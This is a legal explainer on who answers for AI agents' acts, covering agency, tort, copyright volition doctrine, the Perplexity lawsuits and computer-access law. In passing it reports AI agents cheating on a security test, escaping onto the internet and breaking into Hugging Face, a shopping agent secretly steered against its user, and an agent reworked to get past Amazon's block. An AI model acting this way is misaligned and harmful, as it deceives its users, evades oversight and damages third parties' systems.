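# Who Is Legally Responsible for What an AI Agent Does

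## What has to be decided when an AI agent causes harm

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal set by a person. AI agents browse websites, buy goods, book travel, write and run code, and change or delete files, much of it without anyone watching each step. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that agents, like humans, make imperfect decisions, so wider use will inevitably cause some harm. When that happens, a court has to connect what the software did to a person or company. This step, called attribution, means treating the software's action as that person's or company's own.

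Many earlier disputes about AI concerned what a system wrote. An AI agent can also take actions, such as logging in to an account or placing an order, and other bodies of law apply to these. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, lists agency, tort, contract and computer access among them. Judges and legislators developed all of these with human beings in mind, and each has its own test for who is responsible.

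### The parties and what each controls

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides an AI agent product into the language model, the "wrapper" that coordinates the work, and the outside software services that the wrapper uses as tools. A different company may supply each part. The model developer trains the model. The product developer builds the wrapper and sells the result, for example as a purchasing assistant. The deployer is the business that puts the AI agent to work, and the user is the person who gives it a particular task. A third party is anyone outside these relationships whom the AI agent's acts affect.

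| Party | What it controls | What it often does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, and so what the model can do and what it tends to refuse | How customers will use the model |
| Product developer | Standing instructions, the choice of tools, default settings | Weaknesses in a model that another company trained |
| Deployer | Permissions: which accounts, files and means of payment the AI agent can reach, and which steps need approval | Weaknesses that companies further up the chain have found |
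| User | The task, and often the approvals as they come up | The standing instructions, and the steps between task and result |
| Third party | Only its own systems and terms | That an AI agent is involved at all |

One person or company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains models and also sells an agent that performs tasks in a web browser, and a sole trader who buys such a product is both its deployer and its user. The names for the roles also vary. The EU's AI Act calls the developer of an AI system its "provider", and some US bills call the deployer an "operator".

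Developers can control an AI agent in ways its users can't see. Users rarely get to read the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent that its developer has set up to favour retailers who share their revenue with the developer, while the user believes the agent is shopping on the user's behalf. Christina Lee, a law professor whose work the article summarises, calls such developers "shadow principals" because they steer the agent without having any recognised place in the law on acting for others.

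Knowledge is also scattered among the companies in the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines what each company can see and concludes that none can see everything. Companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. Some risks arise only when two companies' technologies are combined, so inspecting either one alone would not reveal them. Reed and colleagues infer that a rule placing every duty on one party would make it answer for things it could neither know nor control. They are writing about regulators, but a court dividing a loss faces the same difficulty. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) places the largest remaining liability gaps with model developers.

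### Why a person has to answer

An AI agent cannot usefully be a defendant. It owns nothing, so it could not pay a judgment or a fine, and it cannot be imprisoned. In law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for another, the principal, who has the right to control what the agent does. A purchasing clerk can be an agent in this sense, but a purchasing program cannot, however capable it is. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the US law on acting for others, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it.

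In a proposal that The Regulatory Review also describes, Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors would place legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons. A court could then judge the software's conduct against those duties, but a person or company would still have to compensate the victim.

Courts can attribute a machine's output to a company even when no employee chose it. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the answers themselves, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in 2024, raised the same problem. It told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, although nobody at City Hall had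 coded that answer. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal from three Harvard researchers to treat such a system like a small dog with a known owner, so that the city would be responsible for it. The researchers worry more about dangerous systems whose responsible owner can't be found.

Both cases are fairly easy because Google and the city offered the output to the public under their own names. The choice of defendant is much less obvious when an AI agent acts on a stranger's computer, on one company's instructions, using a second company's product and a third company's model.

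### The basic terms of liability

Most claims for accidental harm fall under tort law, the body of rules on civil wrongs. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), written for members of the US Congress, sets out the main distinctions.

Negligence is liability for a lack of reasonable care. The plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law recognises. The plaintiff does not have to prove that the defendant meant any harm. For example, a driver who hits someone while looking at a phone is negligent.

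Strict liability does not depend on how careful the defendant was. Under products liability, for example, the commercial seller of a defective product pays for the injury that the defect causes.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two proposals in Congress that differ on whether a developer must have been careless to be liable. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they had not reasonably restricted their models' ability to hack, which is a negligence standard. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), doubts that courts would apply this stricter standard to AI companies under current law, at least where judges regard the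 technology as good for society. If he is right, plaintiffs would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has hardly settled what careful practice is.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. Its best-known form is respondeat superior, the rule that an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their work. If the driver with the phone was making deliveries in the company's van, the injured person can sue the company, even if the company itself was not careless.

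In copyright law, direct liability falls on the person who copies, performs or distributes a work without permission. Secondary liability falls on someone else for that person's infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains its two forms. Vicarious infringement applies to a party that profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Courts have applied it to the owner of an entertainment venue where musicians played songs without permission. Contributory infringement requires intent. The Supreme Court held in March 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, that a plaintiff can show this intent only if the defendant induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it, and that knowing some customers infringe is not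 enough.

### The order of the questions

With these terms in hand, a court or an adviser can work through an incident in a regular order.

1. Who performed the act that the statute names? Copyright law names copying, and computer-access law names entering a computer without permission. A machine carried out the physical event, so somebody has to decide whose act it was.
2. With what state of mind? Some laws require intent or knowledge. Others require neither.
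3. What caused the harm? In negligence the injury must be one that would not have happened but for the defendant's breach. The breach must also be its proximate cause, which typically limits a defendant's liability to injuries that the defendant could reasonably anticipate.
4. For whom did the AI agent act? Between humans this often turns on authority. Under the rules in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, a principal can be bound by what it told its legal agent (actual authority) or by what it led an outsider to believe (apparent authority).
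5. Who pays what share? Several parties may be responsible for one loss, and a court may have to divide it among them. Lawyers call this apportionment.

Few cases require answers to all five questions. A dispute over whether a contract exists may go straight to the fourth. An ordinary negligence claim involves no statutory act and depends mainly on whether the defendant took reasonable care and whether the failure to do so caused the harm.

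Because the tests differ, one event can have different legal outcomes. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which were trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not expected this. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when the software initiated the break-in and its makers did not foresee it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an AI agent might commit acts for which a person would be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc reports. His argument is most convincing for laws that require intent. A negligence claim over such a break-in would depend on whether the company had taken reasonable care to contain and monitor its software, and the company's surprise alone would not defeat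 the claim. The plaintiff would still face difficulties, since courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses than for injuries or property damage.

In copyright, whether intent must be proved depends on who the court decides made the copy, even when the files and servers are identical. If the court finds that the company made it, the company can owe damages without having meant to infringe, and willfulness only raises the maximum statutory award from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. If it finds that a customer made the copy and the company merely helped, the claim for contributory infringement fails without proof of intent.

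### An invented case: the paper order

An employee tells their employer's AI purchasing agent to restock paper for up to $5,000. A software company built the agent on another company's model. The employee is the user, the employer is the deployer, the software company is the product developer, and the other company is the model developer.

The AI agent copies a supplier's photo catalogue. It enters the supplier's website, although the site's terms forbid AI agents. It orders $50,000 of paper to qualify for a discount. It also deletes a shared folder, which costs another firm $200,000.

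The copying raises a question of copyright law. The visit to the website raises one of computer access, which is also the subject of Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent. The order falls under contract and agency law, and the lost folder mainly under tort law. The one sentence the employee typed could therefore lead to four claims, from one claimant or several, each requiring proof of quite different things.

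### What greater autonomy changes

An older purchasing program would have followed a script, such as ordering a particular item from a particular supplier when stock fell below a certain level. Whoever wrote the script decided every step, so a court determining whose act the order was had an obvious candidate. The employee in the paper case decided only what to buy and the most it should cost, and left everything else to the AI agent. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the AI system has.

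A user's instruction therefore only partly determines what an AI agent does. In *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2025) imagine two researchers who both ask OpenAI's DeepResearch to analyse "climate policy efficacy". One gets a report built on econometric models and the other gets a report about political feasibility, because the software found different journals. An agent might even use sources other than those its user specified. These examples are hypothetical and don't show how often agents stray in practice. Incomplete instructions are also an old problem. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that both computer science and the law of agency have well-developed ideas about keeping an agent to what its principal wants, but that computer scientists have given much less thought to loyalty and to the third parties an agent deals with.

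AI agents also take more steps without a human decision. In some commercial tools, one instruction leads an AI agent to start other agents, called sub-agents, which act without asking the user to confirm each action. Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a warning from earlier research that several consequential actions may follow before anyone notices. Jordi Weinstock, one of the Harvard researchers behind the comparison with dogs, describes in Farrar's article a single task spread over thousands of sub-agents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided which step. A deployer can restore some human decisions by adding approval gates, points at which the AI agent must stop until a person consents to its next action. But people who approve many requests may start to rubber-stamp them without really considering each one.

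Scholars disagree about how much difficulty the law faces because an AI agent chooses its own means. Employees also choose their own means, and their employers have long been held responsible for their acts. Reed and colleagues think this comparison is limited because an AI agent is less predictable than an employee. It may, for example, mistake a correlation for a cause or take risks that its user would never accept. They add that responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine has never been absolute, and depends on what the responsible person could foresee and what precautions that person took. This basis for responsibility is weaker if nobody could foresee the act. Herbosch is less concerned, and argues that tort law needs targeted refinements and that the distinctive problems arise only with complex systems and systems that benefit third parties. A California statute already addresses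 one part of the dispute by barring defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

When an agent acts autonomously, the relevant human decisions also come earlier. Nobody at the paper buyer's office chose to delete the folder, but somebody chose to let a purchasing program reach it, and somebody at the product developer decided whether a deletion would need approval by default. A plaintiff looking for a human act to complain about will often have to look at choices like these, made before the employee typed anything.

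## Deciding who made a copy under the volitional-conduct rule

US law imposes strict liability for direct copyright infringement. Clarida (2024), in *Looking for "The Person Who Actually Presses the Button"*, notes that George Harrison lost a lawsuit over "My Sweet Lord" even though the judge did not believe Harrison had copied the older song deliberately.

A message on the internet passes through several companies' computers, and each of them stores a copy. If owning the computer were enough to infringe, all those companies would infringe whenever a customer sent something unlawful. Judges have avoided this by requiring "volitional conduct", meaning that the defendant's own conduct, and not only its machine, must have caused the copy. The phrase does not appear in the Copyright Act, and it is misleading because "volition" suggests intention, which strict liability does not require. Courts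 have disagreed about its meaning for thirty years.

### From newsgroups to remote recorders

The rule began in 1995 with *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom*. A critic of Scientology posted works by the church's founder to an online newsgroup. Netcom supplied the internet connection, and its computers automatically stored the messages for eleven days and passed copies to other servers. A federal court in California wrote that there should be "some element of volition or causation", and found none where a company's system "is merely used to create a copy by a third party". Copyhype, a blog on copyright law, says the court feared a theory that would make the entire internet liable for things nobody could reasonably deter. Netcom could still face a claim of secondary liability for its part in the user's infringement.

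In *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), LoopNet ran a website for commercial property listings, and its users uploaded photographs that belonged to CoStar. Nobody at Netcom had looked at the messages, but a LoopNet employee checked each photograph and clicked a button to accept it before it appeared. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, still held that LoopNet was not a direct infringer, over one judge's strong dissent. The court said a direct infringer must be a person who "causes in some meaningful way an infringement", and the majority thought the user had begun the process. LoopNet's screening also counted in its favour because it reduced the amount of infringing material.

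The same court reached the opposite result in *Quantum v. Sprint* (2009), where Sprint's computers copied software into memory whenever they started up. The court attributed the copies to Sprint because its own employees had started the machines and no outside user was involved. It rejected Sprint's argument that automatic copying was not volitional.

The best-known phrase about volition, "the person who actually presses the button", comes from *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). The cable company Cablevision let customers record programmes on its servers instead of on a box at home, and the programmes' owners sued it for direct infringement only. The Second Circuit, whose rulings bind the federal courts in New York, held that the customer made each recording. It compared Cablevision to a shop that charges customers to use its photocopier, and reasoned that whoever presses the button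 supplies the volition. Cablevision had chosen which channels customers could record, but the judges did not find that choice "sufficiently proximate" to the copying. They left open whether a company could contribute so much to a copy that it would be directly liable even though someone else made it.

Copyhype regards this as a sharp departure from *Netcom*. Netcom passively carried whatever its users sent, while Cablevision designed and ran a commercial service that gave customers access to programmes they would not otherwise have had.

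In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court considered a service that ran thousands of tiny antennas. When a subscriber picked a broadcast programme, the system tuned an antenna, recorded the programme in that subscriber's folder and streamed it over the internet. The Court held that Aereo itself performed the programmes publicly, largely because it resembled the cable systems that Congress had meant to cover. The majority did not mention volition, but Justice Scalia's dissent treated the requirement as settled law. Scalia reasoned that a copy shop does not infringe when a customer misuses the photocopier, but a video-on-demand service can, because it chooses the films on offer. Aereo's subscribers chose the programmes, so Scalia would have rejected the direct infringement claim. Appeals courts have since read the majority's silence on volition as acceptance of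 the rule.

Three years later, in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews*, the Ninth Circuit on the US west coast wrote that volition here "does not really mean an 'act of willing or choosing'" and that it stands for proximate causation. Giganews sold access to newsgroups where other people had posted Perfect 10's pictures, and Perfect 10 lost because it could not show that Giganews had caused the copying. In a 2019 case over photographs on the property site Zillow, the same court said a website operator could be a direct infringer if it selected the material, instigated the copying, or exercised control beyond the general running of the site.

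In *BWP Media v. Polyvore* (2019), Second Circuit judges disagreed about what volition means. Polyvore let users clip pictures from other websites and arrange them in collages. The court sent the case back because Polyvore's system might have made further copies of BWP's photographs that no user had requested. All three judges wrote separately about volition. Judge Walker, who had written *Cartoon Network*, wrote that volition and causation are different requirements, although they may often lead to the same result. Judge Newman saw no reason to give "volition" a separate meaning and wanted courts to say "causation" instead.

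Another panel of the Second Circuit ignored that debate in *ABKCO v. Sagan* (2022). William Sagan bought a collection of bootleg concert recordings, chose which ones to sell online, and told his chief technology officer to digitise and post them. The court held that Sagan could not be directly liable because there was no evidence that he had pressed the button himself. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

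### One last actor, or several causes

*ABKCO* shows why the definition matters. If the rule assigns each copy to the last person to act, each copy has one maker and everyone else is at most a helper. If the rule instead requires proximate cause, the ordinary legal limit on which causes of a harm count, two or more parties can directly infringe the same work. Copyhype, citing the law professor Robert Denicola, calls volitional conduct at best an unnecessary synonym for proximate cause.

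Clarida describes how the second reading would explain the cases. Cablevision and its customers both acted deliberately, so it makes little sense to call only one party's conduct volitional. But the customers chose independently what to record, and in tort law another person's independent choice can end the responsibility of the person who set things up. Sagan's employee made no such choice. He pressed the button under orders, so his act should not have protected the man who gave them. The First Circuit had already reached that result on similar facts in 2012, when it held an archbishop directly liable after a colleague posted infringing material on the archbishop's instructions.

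Tort law can also hold more than one person liable for the same harm. Clarida cites a New York case in which a passenger urged a driver to follow another car, which led to a high-speed chase that killed the other car's driver. The court refused to dismiss the claim against the passenger, even though the passenger had not controlled the car.

Judge Walker objects that proximate cause is a confusing doctrine that belongs to negligence, which rarely matters in copyright. The claim that it belongs to negligence is weak, because every tort requires a causal link, even under strict liability. Someone who keeps a tiger, for example, is liable only for what that tiger does. The complaint that the doctrine is confusing is stronger. Clarida admits that lawyers have compared proximate cause to Aladdin's lamp because it can produce whatever result a court wants. A company designing a product would like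 to know beforehand whether it will be liable, and "who pressed the button?" seems easier to answer in advance. Still, Walker's own opinion in *Cartoon Network* used the word "proximate" and quoted a tort textbook, which is hard to reconcile with his objection.

The choice may also affect what a jury thinks relevant. In an experiment Clarida describes, a professor and a staff member each take a pen, which leaves none for an important phone message. Only the professor has broken a rule by taking one. Most respondents blamed the professor, although both had contributed equally. Jurors who reason like this would be harder on a company that knew about a copying problem and did nothing.

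Goranin (2025), in *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also sees the rule as one of proximate causation. It developed because courts had decided that loading a work into a computer's memory makes a copy, so a network could hardly operate without infringing. After testing how well the old comparisons with photocopiers and copy shops fit generative AI, he proposes a jury instruction for applying the rule to it and explores how the analysis might account for a developer's precautions.

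Even under strict liability, a developer's precautions can be evidence of causation. If the developer blocks long verbatim passages and a user tricks the system into producing one anyway, the user looks like the cause. If the developer installed no filter and ordinary questions produce whole articles, the user's contribution looks much smaller. Goranin treats the volitional-conduct rule as a complement to fair use and secondary liability, and does not expect it to decide cases alone.

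### What *Cox v. Sony* took away

For a long time, a company that escaped direct liability could still be liable for helping its customers infringe. Justice Scalia relied on this in *Aereo*, writing that the volition rule does not excuse defendants but serves to "channel the claims against them into the correct analytical track".

In March 2026 the Supreme Court greatly narrowed contributory liability for copyright infringement. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 160,000 notices about subscribers sharing music, and Cox had kept many of those subscribers connected. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit set aside the finding of vicarious liability because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement, but it upheld contributory liability. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling on contributory liability because Cox had neither induced the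 infringement nor tailored its service to it.

To induce infringement, a provider must actively encourage it through specific acts, as the file-sharing company Grokster did when it promoted its software as a tool for infringing. Courts in New York previously applied a looser standard, under which a defendant was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Perplexity AI's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026) treats that standard as no longer valid. It also cites Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result in *Cox* but observed that the majority had ruled out other common-law theories, such as aiding and abetting.

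Lower courts have yet to decide how far *Cox* reaches. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, relied on the decision when it tried to narrow a lawsuit by film studios. The studios replied that Midjourney was misreading *Cox* and that claims of intentionally promoting infringement survive, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

Now that the Supreme Court has cut back secondary liability in *Cox*, copyright owners have good reason to argue that a company made the copy itself. Copyhype quotes the law professor Guy Rub and the attorney Aaron Moss, who both expect volitional conduct to matter more as a result. It goes further and argues that courts should reconsider the volition rule, because the rule developed with secondary liability as a backstop. This is a policy argument. Nothing in *Cox* obliges a court to widen direct liability, and a defendant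 can say that Congress should fill any gap. The argument is stronger against the strict button test, which relied most heavily on secondary liability to catch companies that profit from copying. A causal test would not necessarily endanger ordinary internet providers, because courts could still treat them as Netcom was treated, and the statutory safe harbours for online services would still apply.

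### Perplexity's defence

Perplexity runs what it calls an answer engine. When a user types a question, the system searches the web and passes the question and the pages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued Perplexity in December 2025, claiming that it copied their articles when it collected them and again when it reproduced them in answers. Perplexity has asked the court to dismiss the second claim.

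Spencer West's *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield* notes that most AI companies in copyright cases have relied mainly on fair use. Perplexity argues instead that its users make the answers. It says that everything after the user's question is automatic, and that the newspapers suing it identify no act by anyone else between the prompt and the output. It relies chiefly on *Cartoon Network*, which held that a cable company did not make its customers' recordings, even though it selected the channels. Perplexity argues that a general-purpose tool is even further from making the copy.

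The newspapers' examples partly support this argument. In many of them, the user asked for the contents of a particular article or its first five paragraphs. Perplexity AI suspects that the newspapers or their lawyers typed these prompts, and calls this "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour. By its count, the complaints give specific examples for only eleven registered works out of millions.

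The publishers answer that Perplexity did far more than supply a machine. In a brief summarised in MLex's *Chicago Tribune, New York Times defend copyright claims against Perplexity AI* (2026), they wrote that "Perplexity itself scraped, crawled, copied, and curated" their content to generate answers. They add that the company encouraged people to "skip the links" and get their news from its answers, which would support a claim of inducement even under *Cox*. MLex's *Britannica, Webster defend US copyright claims against Perplexity* (2025) reports that, in a separate suit, Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster accuse Perplexity of describing its technology piecemeal to shift liability to its users.

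The strength of Perplexity's argument depends on what the user typed. A user who names an article and asks for its text has chosen the work, much as a Cablevision customer chose a programme. But when a user asks what happened in Chicago yesterday, Perplexity's system selects which articles to fetch and how closely to follow their wording. If it returns four paragraphs of the Tribune, the user may not know that they are copied. In that case, Perplexity is closer to Scalia's video-on-demand service than to a photocopier. The complaints allege verbatim copying in answers to questions about what the newspapers have reported, so the court may have to consider both kinds of prompt.

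Earlier rulings do not settle the point. In December 2025 a New York judge, Sidney Stein, let claims over ChatGPT's outputs go forward (Sookman 2025), but Perplexity AI notes that nobody had raised the volition argument before him. A month earlier, another judge in the same court had refused to dismiss claims against the AI company Cohere, but according to Loeb & Loeb (2025), Cohere had challenged the direct infringement claim only over summaries that could replace the publishers' articles. Perplexity has since made the volition argument against CNN too (Law360, *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on it.

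### When the agent copies something nobody asked for

Perplexity can at least point to a user who asked a question. An AI agent may copy a work that its user never mentioned, because saving it seemed useful for some other goal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are an extreme example. They downloaded private code and data, some of which was then staged in public. *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* (Ritti, 2026) treats this as an open problem for intellectual property law.

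Clarida foresaw in 2024 that a company might defend itself by arguing that the AI both selected the works and started the copying, so no person or company did anything volitional. If a court agreed, the copyright owner would have lost control of the work and have nobody to sue. There would be no direct infringer, and therefore no secondary infringer, because secondary liability requires direct infringement by someone.

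The older cases do not require this result. *Netcom* protected a company because a third party had used its system to make a copy. That reason doesn't apply when no third party asked for the copy. *Polyvore* went back to the lower court because of copies that no user had requested. Perplexity AI concedes that there can be direct liability when an automated system copies without a user's request. It cites *EMI v. MP3tunes* (2016), where a music service had retrieved copyrighted material that no user had specifically requested.

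Polyvore's engineers wrote software that handled every clipped picture in the same way, so any extra copies came from a design that somebody had chosen. An AI agent, however, might save a catalogue on Monday and not on Tuesday, and its developer may never have considered catalogues. The developer could argue that it neither selected the work nor instigated the copy. It is also unclear how the button test applies to the user. Typing a goal into an AI agent is like pressing a button on a photocopier, because a machine does the rest, but it is also like Sagan's instructions to his employee, which the Second Circuit held were not enough.

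Clarida would avoid the puzzle by not asking whether the AI has volition, just as courts never asked whether dynamite had volition before they held the person who used it responsible. The comparison works well for deciding that somebody must answer for the copy, but it is less useful for choosing between a developer and a deployer, because either could be compared to the person who used the dynamite.

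Evan Brown, who writes the blog Internet Cases, offers more specific guidance in Internet Cases' *When the machine gets you in trouble*. He finds three factors in *Netcom*, *Aereo* and *Amazon v. Perplexity*, an August 2026 ruling on computer access that treated the user as the person entering Amazon's site:

1. How specifically the human defined the objective, and how far the means were left open.
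2. Whether the system was general-purpose or built to produce the specific result that triggers liability.
3. How far the event followed from ordinary, foreseeable use, as opposed to a path that the company had engineered.

Brown gives most weight to design. He expects agents to become more autonomous, so a test based on autonomy would only move in one direction. An agent built to get around paywalls resembles Aereo, while one that touches a protected work during an ordinary errand resembles Netcom. The three factors are Brown's reading of three decisions, two of them about copyright, and no court has announced them as a test. They also work less well when the user didn't request the copy. The first factor weighs against finding that the user made the copy if the user never mentioned the work, and the second weighs against finding that the developer made it if the developer built a general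 tool. A court would then have to decide, under the third factor, whether such copying was a foreseeable part of the job.

The legal scholar Michael Goodyear proposes a different way to preserve the claim, which is to treat the AI system as a fictitious direct infringer and then ask which people or companies are secondarily liable for what it did. The claim would not depend on treating a user as the one who made the copy. Since *Cox*, however, a copyright owner alleging contributory infringement has to show inducement or a service tailored to infringement, and offering a general-purpose purchasing agent involves neither. Vicarious liability would be the better route, because the company that runs an AI agent can usually supervise it. The owner would still need to prove a direct financial benefit from the infringement, which may be easy for an agent that sells news summaries and hard for one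 that buys stationery.

### Courts that look to the operator

German judges have been quicker to attribute an AI system's output to the company that runs it. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court decided a claim by GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists, over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT could reproduce. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that its users were responsible for the outputs, because simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics and OpenAI had selected the training data, built the models and operated them. The court also held that the models themselves contained copies of the lyrics. Because the court relied on the prompts being simple, the answer might be different where a user works hard to extract a text.

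The June 2026 German ruling on Google's AI summaries uses similar reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about copying because Google's defence concerned accuracy.

Two Chinese courts have divided responsibility according to who supplied the material, in cases involving the Japanese superhero Ultraman. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held that a website that generated pictures of Ultraman had itself copied and adapted the character, although the site used another company's model. It faulted the operator for offering no complaints channel and no warning to users. Later that year the Hangzhou Internet Court held that a platform where users had uploaded Ultraman pictures and trained small add-on models on them had contributed to its users' infringement, which it should have noticed. The awards were small, 10,000 and 30,000 yuan. The Guangzhou decision is more interesting for AI agents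 because it held the business offering the service directly liable and did not let it shift responsibility to the model developer.

The EU's highest court may soon give its own answer in *Like Company v. Google*, which concerns press publishers' right over online uses of their articles. That right is related to copyright but separate from it. A user had asked Google's Gemini to summarise a Hungarian website's article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. According to Rijo (2026), *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, the summary included a pool, with measurements, that the article had never mentioned. In November 2026 the court's adviser wrote in Szpunar (2026), *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, that he thinks a chatbot can infringe if it gets past a paywall or a block on bots, or if its answer follows the article's telling of the story so closely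 that readers no longer need the original.

His opinion separately addresses whether the provider carries out these acts. According to Закон і Бізнес's *Чатботи зі штучним інтелектом можуть порушувати права видавців преси* (2026), an article in a Ukrainian legal newspaper, the provider is responsible if such use is built into its business model or if it did not take proper measures to prevent it. The user's naming of the article, which Perplexity stresses, would not be decisive under this test. Precautions would matter more than they have in US cases so far, much as Goranin contemplates. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. On the dolphins, Rijo reports that the adviser doubted Google had infringed at all.

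### The copied catalogue

In the hypothetical paper order, the purchasing agent copied the supplier's photographs, though the employee never mentioned them. Under US law, small differences in the facts change who would likely count as the maker of the copies.

| How the copying came about | Most likely direct infringer | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| The employee told the AI agent to save the photographs | The employee, with the employer answering for the employee's act | *Cartoon Network* |
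| The employer had set up the AI agent to collect pictures from every supplier | The employer | *Quantum v. Sprint* |
| The product saves pictures from every site it visits, by default | The software company that built it | *Polyvore*, *MP3tunes* |
| The AI agent saved them on this one occasion, and nobody had planned it | Unsettled | None |

The last row is the hard case. A court that asks only who pressed the button will settle on the employee, whose instruction was the last human act. But that instruction was to buy paper. Treating it as a choice to copy photographs would stretch *Cartoon Network* a long way, because Cablevision's customers chose the programmes they recorded.

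A court that asks about proximate cause can consider more facts. A purchasing agent has to look at catalogues, so it is not surprising that one sometimes saves copies of what it views. The software company could have anticipated this and limited what the product stores. The employer chose to use the product and gave it somewhere to save the files. They could both be direct infringers of the copyright in the same photographs. The case against the software company is stronger if the agent runs on that company's own servers, though *Cartoon Network* shows that owning the servers is not enough to establish direct infringement.

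The case against the model developer is the weakest. The developer supplied a general-purpose model, did not run the purchasing service, and very likely never knew that the supplier existed. A claim for contributory infringement would fail under *Cox* unless the developer had encouraged this kind of copying or tailored its model for it.

If the photographs are American, the supplier must register its copyright in them before it can sue. It will also have to answer a fair use defence if the agent merely compared products and then discarded the files. It can sue the software company and the employer together and plead direct and secondary infringement in the alternative, as the newspapers did against Perplexity, so it need not guess which theory a court will prefer.

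## Deciding who entered a computer, and with what intent

Copyright infringement does not require intent, but the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers only those who access a computer intentionally. When an AI agent visits a website where it is unwelcome, a court therefore has to decide which person or company made the visit and whether they did so intentionally.

### What the statute requires

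Congress passed the CFAA in the 1980s to stop people breaking into other people's computers. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), it extended the law in 1996 to any "protected computer", a term that includes computers used in interstate or foreign commerce. In practice, that means almost anything connected to the internet. The CFAA is a criminal statute, but victims can also sue under it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what a plaintiff has to show about the defendant in a case like Amazon's:

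1. It intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It had no authorization, or it exceeded the access it had.
3. It obtained information as a result.
4. The information came from a protected computer.
5. The conduct caused losses of at least $5,000 within one year.

Most earlier disputes were about authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to search for a licence plate in a police database. Department policy forbade such searches, but he was entitled to use the database, so the Supreme Court held that the search was not a CFAA offence. The Court compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a contract or policy can count as a gate or only a technical barrier can.

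The Ninth Circuit later held, in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), that collecting data from public web pages is not access "without authorization". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that hiQ lost anyway. A lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

Nobody in either case disputed who had accessed the computer. Wu observes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026) that this question rarely came up before AI agents.

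### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity, which the newspapers are suing over its answer engine, also makes a web browser called Comet. Comet runs on the user's own computer like any other browser, but includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant.

Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find a kettle. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser follows them and requests the next page from Amazon, much as it would if the user had clicked. Amazon's servers exchange data only with the user's computer. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the appeal judges found the clearest account of this arrangement in a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, and four other organisations.

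Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not want the company's AI agents in its store. On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier. According to PPC Land, Amazon's complaint alleges that Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours to get around the barrier. Amazon complained twice to Perplexity's chief executive in September. In a letter dated October 31, a lawyer for Amazon accused Perplexity of using its agents "to covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued a few days later.

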